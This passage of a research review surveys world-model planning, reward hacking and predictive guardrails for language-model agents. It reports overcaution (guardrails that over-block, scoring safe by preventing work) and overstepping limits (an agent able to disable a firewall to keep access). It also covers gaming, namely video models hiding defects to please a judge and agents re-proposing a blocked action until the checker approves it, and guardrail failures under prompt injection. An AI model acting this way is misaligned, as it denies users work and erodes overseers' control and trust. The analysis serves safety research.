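No formula based only on ε and δ could allow a longer horizon, because some environments reach the limit exactly. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step until it breaks down. One setting is safe and the other carries a 1% risk of breakdown at each step, but the world model swaps them. At an effective horizon of 11, the safe setting returns 11 and the risky one 10, but the model predicts 10 for the safe setting and 11 for the risky one.

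A tolerance of 1 is stricter for longer horizons because the highest possible return equals the effective horizon. A reversal of 1 is about 9% of the maximum at a horizon of 11 but only 1% at 101. If designers would accept reversals of up to 10% of the maximum, the same limit allows a horizon of about 12 for δ = 0.01 and about 1,100 for δ = 0.0001. The required accuracy then grows in proportion to the horizon rather than its square.

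The guarantee is hard to apply to a real system. It covers only environments with a finite number of states and actions, and calculating δ requires knowing the real environment. Because δ is the largest error anywhere, a model that is accurate almost everywhere but completely wrong about one rare situation has δ = 1 and, for ε = 1, a safe horizon of 2. The bound also describes the worst case, so a planner that looks further ahead than H may never meet a serious reversal.

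### Planning less far ahead with less data

More than a decade earlier, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, found that a planner can do better by looking less far ahead than its task requires. They distinguish the task's discount factor, which is used to evaluate the agent's performance, from the planner's, which its designers can lower.

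They explain the benefit of a lower γ as a way to avoid overfitting, in which a flexible learner fits accidents in its data. Suppose the planner knows the rewards but has to estimate how the world moves from state to state. At γ = 0, the best policy is the one with the highest immediate rewards, so errors in the model can't affect the choice. As γ rises, more policies are best under some possible model, so errors can lead the planner to more wrong choices. In a world with ten states and two actions, there are 1,024 policies that always choose the same action in the same state. For a high enough γ, at least 256 of them could be best, depending on the model.

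Jiang and colleagues also derive a two-part limit on the planner's loss. The first part comes from ignoring distant rewards and shrinks as γ rises. The second comes from errors in the model. It grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)² and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations of each action in each state. Raising the horizon from 10 to 100 multiplies the second part by at least 100, and canceling that increase takes about 10,000 times as much data. The safe-horizon formula implies a similar rate at a fixed tolerance, since reducing a model's sampling error a hundredfold also takes about 10,000 times as much data.

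They tested the prediction in 1,000 randomly generated environments with ten states and two actions, using γ = 0.99 to measure performance. As they raised the planner's own γ, its plans looked steadily better in the estimated model, but in the real environment the plans improved at first and then got worse. The best γ for planning was higher when the model had more data.

The earlier argument for a short horizon was about tampering, where the robot looked far enough ahead to profit from a faulty reward. Forecast errors are a separate reason, because they make a long horizon harmful even when the reward is sound. But a short horizon still leaves out delayed harm, and the longest horizon over which the model is reliable enough to use may be too short to include it.

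One way to ease this conflict is to vary the horizon. A model may be accurate in familiar states and poor elsewhere, but a fixed horizon treats both the same. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets the horizon separately for each state, according to how much error builds up around it. This accumulated error can be split into the error at the next step and the error that builds up afterwards, so an agent can learn to estimate it with the same kind of updates that train a critic. The method learned good policies more efficiently than comparison methods with and without world models. But it looks far ahead only where accumulated error is low, so it may still miss later harm in unfamiliar states.

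### Pessimism where the model is uncertain

The main defence against model exploitation is to lower the score of any plan that passes through situations where the forecast is uncertain, without changing the horizon. Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, established this approach for agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings and so can't test a doubtful forecast by trying it. MOPO subtracts from each predicted reward a penalty proportional to the model's estimated uncertainty. MOReL treats a highly uncertain transition as leading into a trap that the agent can never leave, much as Thomas and colleagues treat a safety violation.

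A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several models on the same data and measure how much their predictions differ. Suppose five models predict returns of 10, 10, 9, 11 and 10 for an ordinary plan, and 30, 2, 25, 1 and 12 for an unusual one. The averages are 10 and 14, so a planner that uses averages chooses the unusual plan. The standard deviations are about 0.7 and 13. Subtracting them from the averages leaves 9.3 for the ordinary plan and less than 1 for the unusual one.

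Pessimism can make an agent avoid good plans as well as bad ones, because it penalizes any plan whose results are unfamiliar. For this reason, some older exploration methods instead send the agent towards uncertain states, where new experience will correct the model. This is sensible when a wrong forecast does little harm, as in a video game, but not when the first mistake could wreck a robot.

The models can also all make the same mistake. If the recordings never show a parcel breaking, all five models may predict that thrown parcels land safely, and the penalty will be close to zero. Uncertainty about the forecast also doesn't measure whether the reward is flawed. A world model trained on many hours of CoastRunners could confidently and accurately predict the boat's circles in the lagoon, but the plan to circle there would still be a hack.

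### Discounting rewards that raters disagree about

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, applies pessimism to the reward as well. The agent has five value estimates for each action, and three raters estimate the action's reward. Its score is

J = μ/(1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h))

where μ is the average value estimate, σ_m is the standard deviation of the five estimates and σ_h is the standard deviation of the raters' figures. The experiments use λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5, so the bottom of the fraction is 1 + σ_m + σ_h. An action with an average value of 8 and standard deviations of 1 and 1 scores 8/3, or about 2.7. An action with an average value of 5 and standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.1 scores 5/1.2, or about 4.2, and the agent prefers it.

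The formula has a flaw when values are negative. An action worth −6 with a total uncertainty of 2 scores −2, while an action certain to be worth −3 scores −3, so the agent would choose the first action even though it is worse and less certain. Singha shows that uncertainty lowers the score of actions with positive values, but does not address this case.

In the main test, an agent crosses a ten-by-ten grid to reach a goal that gives a reward of 10. Three squares are traps, which give an observed reward of 4 per visit but are bad under the true reward. Over the last 100 episodes, an ordinary agent visited traps about 4,290 times, while the uncertainty-aware agent visited them 274 times, or 93.6% fewer. Three other standard algorithms did no better than the ordinary agent.

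Two features of the experiment weaken this result. First, the raters are simulated, and one is programmed to be much noisier on traps (standard deviation 1.0) than on other squares (0.2). High disagreement therefore marks the squares the agent is supposed to avoid. Singha openly assumes that the error in a reward is limited by how uncertain the estimates are. But a reward can also be wrong because every rater is fooled equally, as with the false claims about televisions.

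A version without the raters' disagreement is a fairer test. On a smaller grid with one trap, this version reduced trap visits from about 16 to 4, while the full method reduced them to 0. Disagreement among value estimates evidently helps, but it tends to fade as the agent gains experience, including experience of the trap.

Second, the agent may have avoided the traps by failing at the task. Its average reward on the large grid was 1.23. Its few visits to traps would add about 11 points per episode, and 80 steps at a penalty of 0.1 each would subtract 8, which leaves no room for the 10 points at the goal. On the smaller grid, the reported true return is −4.0, exactly the penalty for walking all 40 steps without reaching the goal. The observed return in the same row is 9.1, about what the agent would earn by walking straight to the goal. The two returns must come from different behaviour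 unless the true reward leaves out the goal. The paper also reports the gap between them as 3.2, although its own definition makes it 13.1.

### World models that learn to please a judge

In the cases so far, a planner exploits accidental errors in the world model. Training can also push the world model itself towards misleading forecasts. *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies models that take an opening image and an instruction and generate a video of a robot carrying out the instruction. Developers increasingly refine such models with reinforcement learning, using a second model to score each video.

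When Li and colleagues trained video models this way with two general-purpose reward models, the videos hardly improved. They found four recurring ways in which videos earned high scores without showing the task done properly:

- Blur, shadows or objects in the foreground hid physical defects.
- The robot stood still or barely moved, which left little to get wrong.
- The background became simpler.
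- The video matched the instruction on the surface but broke physical laws.

This is reward hacking, because here the world model is the policy and the video is its action. It matters for planning because the blur hides a collision that a planner needs to detect. The experiments did not connect these models to a planner, so it is unknown how much such training would harm plans.

Their remedy is a more careful judge. It first describes the video without access to the instruction, so the instruction is less likely to bias the description. It then lists what the instruction requires, compares the list with the description, and rechecks any disputed frames. Finally, a fixed rule gives no reward if the task failed or if the video doesn't show enough to tell whether it succeeded. Without this rule, a sharp and physically plausible video of a robot failing its task would still earn 0.3 out of 1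 for its appearance and motion.

Li and colleagues tested the judges on 60 clips labelled as failures or as impossible to verify. Both general-purpose reward models gave all 60 a positive reward. The new judge gave a positive reward to none when it used one language model and to three when it used another. Without the final rule, those counts rose to 48 and 51, so the rule accounts for most of the improvement.

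The comparison overstates the new judge's advantage. The two general-purpose models didn't give a score of zero to any of the 80 clips, good or bad, in this part of the test, so they would have failed even with very low scores for the bad ones. The labels came from an automatic process, not from people. Li and colleagues also revised their judge through 16 versions using the same videos, and they acknowledge that the results don't show how it would do on new videos.

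They present this as an alternative to keeping a model close to its training data, which prevents some hacking but also stops the model from discovering varied behaviour. In their view, developers can allow a wider search if they check the results more thoroughly.

### The case against optimising an evaluation

Alex Turner, who led the work on attainable utility preservation, doubts that better checking can keep up with a wider search. In a 2022 essay, *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, he considers an agent that searches possible plans for the one an evaluator rates highest. The evaluator could be a reward model, a person or a calculation inside the agent. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and no realistic evaluator judges all of them correctly. The agent is therefore driven towards plans that the evaluator overrates, because those get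 the highest ratings.

In Turner's example, an agent is supposed to make diamonds, and a group of enhanced humans has 5,000 years to work out how many diamonds a plan would produce. Turner argues that some possible plan, a long sequence of commands, would impair the judgement of anyone who studied it and lead them to report an enormous number. The agent only has to include that plan in its search and choose by the rating, without tampering with anything in the world.

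Turner's alternative is an agent that values diamonds, not ratings of diamonds. He compares it to a child who cares about working hard rather than about being judged hard-working. Only a child who cares about the judgment has a reason to look for behaviour that would be wrongly praised.

The replies to the essay raise several objections:

- **Planning is useful.** One commenter argued that developers will build systems that search for high-scoring plans unless planning turns out to be ineffective or everyone agrees to avoid it, so researchers need to make such systems safe. Turner answered that he objects to making the evaluation the goal, and not to planning as such.
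- **A narrower search is still a search.** An agent that rules out most plans may find a deceptive one among the rest. People consider only a few ideas at a time, and still fall for scams and join cults. Turner accepted that this happens more than he had allowed for, but thought that an agent which cared about the outcome would try to avoid such plans, whereas one that cared about the rating would seek them out.
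- **Evaluators can be strengthened.** Charitable funders receive proposals written to impress them, and respond by checking more carefully, without concluding that funding is hopeless. Turner replied that funders have to live with such applicants, but nobody designing a system from scratch should fill it with them.
- **Agents need not take the maximum.** Another commenter proposed choosing plans at random, with higher-rated plans more likely, because taking the maximum of uncertain estimates selects for noise. This helps when the ratings are close. If one plan's rating is far too high, the agent will still choose it almost every time.

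Another suggestion was that a capable agent would examine how it chooses plans. Before rating every possible plan, it could ask what usually happens when it chooses that way, predict that it would fool itself, and use another method.

Whether this works depends on where the error lies. If the parcel-sorting robot has the true reward but a faulty world model, it might throw the parcels expecting a reward of 20 and get 0. That is a failure by its own standard, so it has good reason to distrust surprisingly good forecasts, and it can use the result to correct its model. A robot that gets a proxy reward for re-scanning one parcel receives exactly what it predicted. Examining its planning method would reveal no mistake, because the plan succeeded by the robot's standard. The same is true of an agent whose goal is the rating itself.

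Turner's argument rests on reasoning, not experiments. It is strongest for an agent that compares every possible plan and weaker for one that considers only a handful.

### Which methods limit the search?

A short horizon limits the search most directly because it reduces the number of possible plans. The version of SafeDreamer that plans before every action is more exposed to errors in the forecast. If its world model overrates an unusual sequence of actions, later rounds of sampling will concentrate on that sequence.

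Training with MONA doesn't search over sequences of actions, because each action earns only its own reward and approval. But the agent still learns to take whatever individual actions the overseer rates highly, so Turner's objection applies to each step, though not to the whole plan.

MCVL uses its frozen reward model and critic only to compare two copies of the agent, and never trains a policy to maximize the scores from those models. Opryshko and colleagues also tested a simpler method that did train the agent on a frozen reward model. That method collapsed in one of the Ant runs, as Turner would expect.

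ReQueST uses the same kind of search to help developers test the evaluator. The search finds overrated plans, which would be dangerous for an agent to carry out, and a person corrects their ratings before any agent acts on them.

Language-model agents usually narrow the search by comparing a few proposed actions. If the evaluator overrates one worthless action in a thousand, a shortlist of five will include one in only about 0.5% of decisions, but an agent that makes a thousand decisions will still encounter about five. This calculation also assumes that the proposals are independent of the evaluator's errors. If developers have trained the language model to propose actions that the same evaluator rates highly, most of the search took place during training, and the evaluator may overrate all five actions on the shortlist.

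## Do consequence forecasts make language-model agents safer?

Guardrails that forecast the consequences of a language-model agent's actions usually reduce recorded violations if they can block actions. It is less clear how much of the reduction comes from the forecasts, because blocking an agent often enough reduces harm whatever the reason.

A predictive guardrail can check an action's predicted outcome against written safety rules, so its standard can differ from the reward used to train the agent. A reactive guardrail checks only whether the action looks safe in the current situation.

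### From a proposed action to a predicted harm

In *SAFEPRED*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe a predictive guardrail for agents that operate ordinary software by clicking and typing. They observed one such agent setting up a project that needed a different version of Python. The agent may change the version the whole computer uses. The project then runs, so a reactive guardrail would probably allow the change. But package managers and important services depend on the old version, and repairing them can mean reinstalling the system.

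SafePred handles each step as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. A language model acting as the world model reads the contents of the screen, the task, the current plan, the last few steps and the safety policies. It predicts what will change on the screen and, separately, how the action will affect the rest of the task, including whether the effect will be hard to undo.
3. The same model lists the policies that the predicted outcome would violate and explains why. A fixed rule converts the list into a risk score.
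4. If the score is no higher than a threshold, which is 0.7 in the published examples, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise SafePred blocks the action, explains the predicted harm, has the agent revise its plan and asks for another action.

In the Python case, the forecast would be a successful upgrade in the short term and broken system services in the long term. The agent could then give the project its own copy of Python.

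SafePred's long-term forecast is a single written judgement about where an action leads. It does not simulate the steps in between because, Chen and colleagues argue, errors accumulate in such simulations and no simulation can anticipate an attacker who interferes halfway through.

The policies determine which predicted outcomes count as harmful. In the experiments, Chen and colleagues extracted them from the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so SafePred had a description of the violations it would be tested on. They also added a general policy against actions that do not advance the user's task. Under this policy, SafePred stopped an agent that kept clicking the same button to create a bookmark folder, and directed it to check in the browser's bookmark manager whether the folder already existed.

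### Large gains, mostly on immediate risks

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as the agent. OS-Harm contains desktop tasks in which the agent may misbehave by itself or meet malicious instructions. WASP tests web agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document for the agent to obey. Compliance is the share of tasks in which a language model judged that the agent broke no policy.

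| Guardrail | OS-Harm compliance | OS-Harm success | WASP compliance | WASP success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| HarmonyGuard (reactive) | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred did best on every measure, but it used nearly twice as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as an agent with no guardrail and took about three times as long to run. HarmonyGuard took about as long as SafePred.

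The largest gain in compliance, from 54.8% to 97.6%, was on WASP. It provides little evidence about distant consequences, because Chen and colleagues classify every attack in WASP as a short-term risk. Their evidence on long-term risks comes from 44 of the 100 tasks in OS-Harm. Without a guardrail, the agent already complied with the policies in 41 of these tasks (93.2%). With SafePred it complied in all 44. It also complied in all 44 with the general safety prompt, but completed only one of them.

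The published success rate for SafePred on the long-term tasks appears to be a mistake. In the February 2026 version it is 35.0%, the same as the rate for all 100 tasks. The rate on the 56 short-term tasks is 42.9%, or 24 successes. If there were 35 successes in total, 11 must have come from the 44 long-term tasks. That is a rate of 25%, which is calculated from the other results and does not appear in the paper. Without a guardrail, the agent succeeded in 10 long-term tasks (22.7%), so SafePred added one success.

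The same correction makes the long-term forecast seem to contribute less to task success. When Chen and colleagues removed that forecast, success on these tasks was 22.7%, which is 12 points below the published 35.0% but only one task below the corrected 25%. Compliance fell back to about 93%, so the forecast apparently prevented three violations. The sample is effectively smaller than 44 tasks, because these appear to be 22 tasks in two versions each.

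### Removing dangerous tools in advance

SafePred intervenes after the agent has chosen an action. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) intervenes earlier by shortening the list of tools the agent can choose from. The guardrail runs on a server that connects agents to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for such connections.

When the agent calls a tool, SafeMCP predicts the state that will follow and classifies it as safe, critical or unsafe. If the state is unsafe, SafeMCP blocks the call. A critical state is harmless in itself, but at least one action from it could lead to a catastrophic failure, so SafeMCP removes the tools that would cause the failure before the agent chooses its next action. In one example, an agent with an administrator's account could switch off a firewall to keep its access to a system. SafeMCP removes the tool for doing so, and the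 agent configures specific ports instead.

Wang and colleagues present this as a limit on the agent's power, meaning the set of actions open to it. They count a state as unsafe if every available action is certain to lead to failure, much like the irrecoverable states that Thomas and colleagues describe for robots. They conclude that any other state has at least one action that carries no risk, which follows if each action has only one possible result. But if every action carried a 50% risk of failure, the state would not count as unsafe, yet a filter that allowed only zero-risk actions would remove every tool.

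Prediction errors can leave a dangerous tool available to the agent or remove one that the task requires. Wang and colleagues report that SafeMCP reduced risks while preserving the agent's usefulness on three benchmarks.

### Training the forecast to help the verdict

A forecast can be accurate and still omit the one event that matters for safety. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training a single language model both to forecast and to judge safety. The model first summarises what it expects to happen in the rest of the run, then uses that summary and the steps so far to decide whether the run is safe.

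The reward for a summary has two parts:

reward = (1 − λ) × similarity + λ × usefulness

Similarity measures how closely the summary matches what happened next in the training example. Usefulness is the average score of several verdicts the model reaches using that summary, with each verdict scored mainly on whether it is correct. With λ = 0.5, a summary with 0.6 for similarity and 0.9 for usefulness scores 0.75 overall.

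Training with only one part worked badly. Xiong and colleagues measure unsafe outcomes by an attack success rate, which also counts unsafe behaviour when there is no attacker. This rate averaged 7.2% across three benchmarks with both parts, 14.5% with similarity alone and 12.9% with usefulness alone. The single-part versions also blocked so much that the agent completed fewer than 40% of harmless tasks on one benchmark, compared with 68% for the full version. Usefulness alone may have failed because a summary can then get a full score without being true, as long as it leads to the right verdict.

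Xiong and colleagues also tested whether forecasting helps. Leaving it out of training raised the average attack success rate from 7.2% to 14.9%, while giving the trained model a summary of the real future lowered the rate from 7.2% to 5.2%. This is better evidence that forecasting helps than SafePred's three prevented violations, because it covers more cases and attacks succeeded less often as the information about the future improved.

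However, the model did worst early in a run, when a warning would be most useful. When it was given only the first quarter of each run, the average rate was 28.0%. On LPS-Bench, which tests long-range planning, the rate was 49.8%, worse than the 33.2% for a reactive guardrail with the same restriction. The training data also came entirely from simulated runs labeled by another language model, GPT-5.5.

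### Forecasts without words

Writing out a forecast takes time, so *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small neural network that compresses the run so far into a fixed-size internal state and predicts the state after the proposed action. From this it calculates one score for immediate danger and another for risk that is building up. Risk can build up when, for example, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared folder and later creates a public link to it. Each operation looks routine, but together they expose confidential data.

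To train the second score, Lin and colleagues label the steps that come before a hazardous action. A step d steps before the hazard gets a target of

exp(−(d − 1)/ρ)

as long as it lies within a fixed range, and 0 if it lies further back. With ρ = 2, for example, the targets for one, two and three steps before the hazard are 1, 0.61 and 0.37. The formula has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.61, so DreamGuard has an effective horizon too, and its designers choose it through ρ.

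DreamGuard then lets the action pass, holds it or blocks it. Lin and colleagues set the thresholds using runs known to be safe. Suppose they have 99 such runs and accept a false alarm rate of 5%. They take the highest score in each run, sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest and use the 95th as the threshold. About 5% of new safe runs of the same kind should then cause a false alarm, but the method doesn't guarantee this rate for other kinds of run.

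On SafetyDrift, the benchmark that supplied its training and calibration data, DreamGuard flagged 96.3% of unsafe runs and 3.7% of safe ones. The SafetyDrift percentages for DreamGuard and the other guardrails are all multiples of 1/27, which suggests a small test set. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, DreamGuard flagged 76.9% of unsafe runs and 29.4% of safe ones.

DreamGuard takes about 25 milliseconds per check, while SafePred took between 7 and 19 seconds in the same tests. SafePred also flagged only 37.0% of unsafe runs on SafetyDrift and gave false alarms on 44.4% of safe ones. Chen and colleagues found 99% compliance on OS-Harm, but they counted whether an agent that received SafePred's advice ended up breaking a policy, so the results don't directly contradict each other. DreamGuard also had an advantage because it was trained on SafetyDrift. Still, the gap is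 large enough to doubt that SafePred would do as well with other agents and rules as it did on OS-Harm.

DreamGuard is fast, but it can only interrupt the agent, while SafePred can suggest a safer action. DreamGuard therefore disrupts the agent's task more.

### No forecast, optional forecasts and enforced checks

The developers of these systems mostly compared complete guardrails with each other. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, instead kept the agent and the method of forecasting the same and varied how much influence the forecast had:

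- With no forecast, the agent acted on its own reasoning.
- With optional forecasts, the agent could ask a world model about a proposed action and was free to ignore the answer.
- With enforced checks, the world model assessed each eligible action and could block it. The agent then had to propose another action, which went through a new check.

They based the forecasts on SafePred's method. In the main comparison, the same language model served as both agent and world model.

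The first set of tasks came from HarnessAudit, a benchmark of digital workflows with limits on which tools, resources and information the agent may use. Its safety score, safety adherence, has a maximum of 100 and falls when the agent oversteps those limits. The second set came from IS-Bench, in which an agent does simulated household tasks. Confirmed safe success is the percentage of these tasks in which the agent reached its goal and demonstrably passed the safety checks.

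| Model | Digital, no forecast | Digital, optional | Digital, enforced | Household, no forecast | Household, optional | Household, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

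On the digital tasks, enforced checks raised safety adherence for all four models, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. Task completion hardly changed for Gemini, but fell by 1.2 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GPT and 8.4 for GLM.

The household results were worse. Enforced checks raised confirmed safe success for Gemini by 12.6 points and lowered it for the other three models. The difference may be partly due to scoring, because safe success in the household requires the agent to finish the task, while safety adherence on the digital tasks does not.

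Some of these differences are probably noise. When Zhao and colleagues tried other world models with Qwen as the agent, they recorded a new baseline without forecasts each time. Safety adherence in the three baselines was 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8, so scores can differ by two points with no change to the guardrail. Gemini's gain on the digital tasks, 2.7 points, is only slightly larger than that, while GLM's gain of 10.1 points is much larger.

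In those extra runs, enforced checks raised Qwen's safety adherence more when Qwen made its own forecasts (8.3 points) than when a separate world model made them (2.7 points with Gemini and 3.7 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash).

Enforced checks used 6.3 times as many tokens per task as no forecast on the digital tasks, and 3.2 times as many on the household tasks. Much of the increase comes from repetition, since every revised action requires another forecast, for which the model must reread the history and the policies.

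### Agents that do not ask, or ask and carry on

Optional forecasts required less computation but had little effect on safety. On the digital tasks, they lowered safety adherence for Qwen and GLM and raised it slightly for the other two models. One reason is that the agents seldom used them. They consulted the world model at least once in 25% to 47% of the digital tasks, depending on the model. On the household tasks, Gemini did so in 16% of tasks, Qwen in 7%, GLM in under 1% and GPT in none.

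*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) likewise reports that many agents avoided calling a world model as a tool, even when it would have improved their foresight, and that larger or more capable models were more likely to avoid it. When agents did use it, they often considered only one possible future, failed to compare the alternatives, or overrode the simulation with their own overconfident reasoning. Zhao and colleagues add that even requiring agents to run simulations did not bring consistent gains in that study.

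In tests by Zhao and colleagues, agents working on digital tasks changed their next action about 90% of the time after consulting a forecast. But the recorded rate of corrections from an unsafe action to a safe one was between 0% and 20%.

Agents also treated a favourable forecast as permission. In one run, an agent had prepared a compliance report and sensibly consulted the world model before filing it, because filing would be irreversible. The world model gave a risk score of 0. The agent took this as confirmation that nothing was left to check and filed the report unchanged. The forecast was wrong, and the benchmark recorded a violation of an access rule.

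Some agents anticipated harm without any external forecast. One switched off an electric fan before cleaning it because wet cleaning could cause a shock. In such cases, a guardrail may add little if its world model is the same model that runs the agent.

### Forecasts get worse further ahead

Zhao and colleagues also tested the forecasts separately from the agents' decisions. They gave seven language models the first part of a recorded run and the proposed next action, then asked whether a particular step would be risky. The step could be that action or a later one, up to the sixth action on the digital tasks and the third on the household tasks.

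Overall accuracy was a poor guide to safety. If 10 of 100 steps are risky, a world model that predicts every step is safe will be right 90% of the time but miss every risky one. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured recall, the share of risky steps that the model identifies, and whether the model named at least one of the rules that a risky step violated. Several models did markedly worse on both measures when predicting steps after the proposed action, even when their overall accuracy hardly changed. The decline was not steady for every model, and some results recovered at later steps.

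These forecasts are harder to make than predictions of a single action's effects, because the world model must also predict what the agent will do next. Errors about the agent add to errors about the environment, but the safe-horizon formula accounts only for errors about the environment.

However, the test may make long-range forecasts look less useful than they are, because it scores predictions for one exact step. If a model predicts that the agent will publish private data at the third action and the agent does so at the fourth, the test counts a false alarm at the third and a missed danger at the fourth. A guardrail that blocked the plan because of this forecast would still have prevented the harm.

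### Reversed forecasts with a high safety score

To find out whether safety depends on the content of the forecasts, Zhao and colleagues altered the feedback from the enforced checks. They also replaced the forecasts with evidence from a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment in which they ran each proposed action and checked the result. With Qwen on the digital tasks, some of the results were:

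| Feedback | Safety adherence | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Sandbox result | 84.7 | 78.3 |

With reversed forecasts, the check blocked actions that the world model predicted would be safe and allowed those it predicted would be risky. Safety adherence was still the highest in the table, probably because the agent could hardly act, as its completion score was only 13.7. If 95 of every 100 proposed actions are safe, a reversed check blocks nearly all of them, and an agent that does so little breaks few rules. The other two models in this test followed the same pattern. GLM scored 87.4 on safety and 19.8 on completion, and Gemini scored 100 and 4.7.

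Safety adherence is also a proxy, because an agent that did nothing would incur no penalties. A guardrail can therefore raise the score by preventing work as well as harm. The general safety prompt had a similar effect on the long-term tasks in OS-Harm, with full compliance but only one success.

The result with irrelevant explanations is harder to interpret because Zhao and colleagues kept the original judgement of whether the action was risky. They did the same in three other versions, which emptied, damaged or padded the explanation. The check could therefore still block an action for a good reason, even when the explanation given to the agent was useless. Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety gains can persist when the predictions are corrupted, but these tests show only that Qwen did not need the explanation to score well on safety. The underlying forecast may still have been necessary.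 Task completion fell by 10.5 points without a relevant explanation. For Gemini, three of the four versions lowered safety adherence as well.

The sandbox removes most of the uncertainty about what the next action will do, so it should have improved safety if wrong forecasts were the main problem. It made no real difference to safety for Qwen or GLM, but raised Gemini's safety adherence from 72.2 to 82.4 and its task completion from 88.2 to 89.7. Zhao and colleagues emphasize the remaining violations and attribute them to agents not using the evidence in later decisions. Another explanation is that the sandbox tests one action at a time, so it cannot detect harm that arises only in combination with later actions.

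### A second chance to get past the check

Asking the agent for another action makes a guardrail more useful, but each new proposal is another chance for the world model to make a mistake, as is each extra plan in a planner's search. Zhao and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and advised switching off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulator did not allow it, so the agent proposed pouring again. The strip was still live, but this time the world model gave a risk score of 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, on the grounds that careful pouring would make the hazard manageable. The guardrail allowed the action, and the agent poured the water, failing both the safety check and the task.

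The agent had followed the advice it received and was not trying to deceive the guardrail. But by making repeated proposals, it in effect searched for an action the world model would approve, and found one that the model had rightly rejected earlier. A guardrail could reduce this risk by requiring evidence that something had changed before approving an action it had already blocked.

### Do these tests involve reward hacking?

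Most of these benchmarks test failures other than reward hacking. WASP and AgentDojo measure whether an agent obeys an attacker's hidden instructions. HarnessAudit covers access to tools and information, IS-Bench covers household hazards, and SafeMCP's evaluation includes a benchmark of power-seeking. An agent can break a rule in any of these settings without having learned to exploit a reward.

OS-Harm comes closest to testing whether forecasts prevent reward hacking. Chen and colleagues chose its long-term tasks using four criteria, one of which is whether an action replaces the true objective with a measure of the agent's performance. They give hard-coding unit test outputs as an example of long-term risk, and this is essentially the single-step hack that Farquhar and colleagues saw in their programming experiment. But without a guardrail, the agent broke a policy in only three of the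 44 long-term tasks. Even if all three were attempts to game a measure, that would be too few to estimate how well a forecast prevents reward hacking. Chen and colleagues also say that existing benchmarks lack delayed and cumulative harms.

A predictive guardrail could still catch some reward hacking, because it does not have to use the agent's reward. Under SafePred's general policy, the guardrail checks whether an action is a meaningful step towards the user's goal. The robot's repeated scans of one parcel are not meaningful steps. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that vague or incomplete policies limit a guardrail even when its forecasts are accurate.

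All of these evaluations also added a guardrail to an agent that had already been trained. Training the agent to earn more reward with the guardrail in place would reinforce any action that earned reward because the world model misjudged it, so the agent could learn to find the guardrail's errors far more reliably than by chance.
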